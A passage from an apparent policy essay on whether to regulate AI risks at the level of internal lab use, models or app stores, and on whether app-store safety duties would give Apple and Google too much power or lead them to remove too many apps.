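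**Systems used only inside a laboratory** have no distribution point. A company might use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before offering it to anyone. If something goes wrong in that time, app stores and phone makers can't intervene, and rules that apply only once a product reaches the public would come too late. The company can inspect and change the whole system, but it may be in a hurry, so outside inspection, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers are more useful here than another safety filter. Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the AI Act covers most AI that companies use internally, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what companies must do to comply.

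These differences make it unwise to regulate every risk at the same point. A government that regulated only models would have missed most of the face-swap apps, and app store rules alone would not cover an open-weight model or a dangerous laboratory experiment.

### Would this give Apple and Google too much power?

Apple and Google already decide which apps most phone owners can easily install. More safety duties would give them more grounds to reject apps, including those that compete with their own AI assistants. Apple could hold a competitor's app in a long safety review while shipping Siri AI in the next system update. Apple's dispute with the EU is already about whether it can share access to the iPhone safely, and outsiders find it hard to judge when such a concern is genuine.

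Safety rules that target app stores also conflict with rules that open platforms to rivals. The Digital Markets Act lets Europeans install apps from stores that Apple and Google don't run, but a safety rule that relies on one tightly controlled store works better if there are no others. Competition law can also discourage stores from enforcing safety rules. When the Grok scandal broke, Musk's companies were suing Apple for allegedly favoring ChatGPT in its store. Removing Grok then would have given them a new argument, even if Apple had a good reason to remove it.

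One reply is that app stores already have this power and, as Veale points out, have long acted as informal regulators. They can remove an app under rules as vague as Apple's ban on anything "just plain creepy". A law could make them publish their tests, apply the same tests to their own products, explain each removal and allow an appeal to someone independent. This would reduce their discretion, even though it adds to their duties. For example, Apple's warning about Grok would have been public, so others could have judged whether it was fair.

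Safety rules for app stores also conflict with opening platforms to competitors less than they appear to. The Digital Markets Act allows companies to take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A government could apply the same safety test to every store above a certain size, so that a new store could compete with Apple's without becoming the place to get apps that Apple removes. And a rule that requires a nudity filter doesn't give Apple grounds to stop people from opening a competing assistant with the iPhone's power button.

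Excessive caution is harder to prevent. If a store faces a fine for every harmful app it misses and loses almost nothing when it removes a harmless one, it will remove too many. Small developers will suffer most, since few can afford a long appeal. Lawmakers could limit penalties to cases where a store ignored a specific warning or failed to carry out regular tests, though they would have to accept that some harmful apps will get through.

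Rules for models can also favor large companies. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that licensing AI developers could protect established ones at the expense of newcomers. Google could benefit from both kinds of rule because it develops leading models and runs one of the two main app stores.
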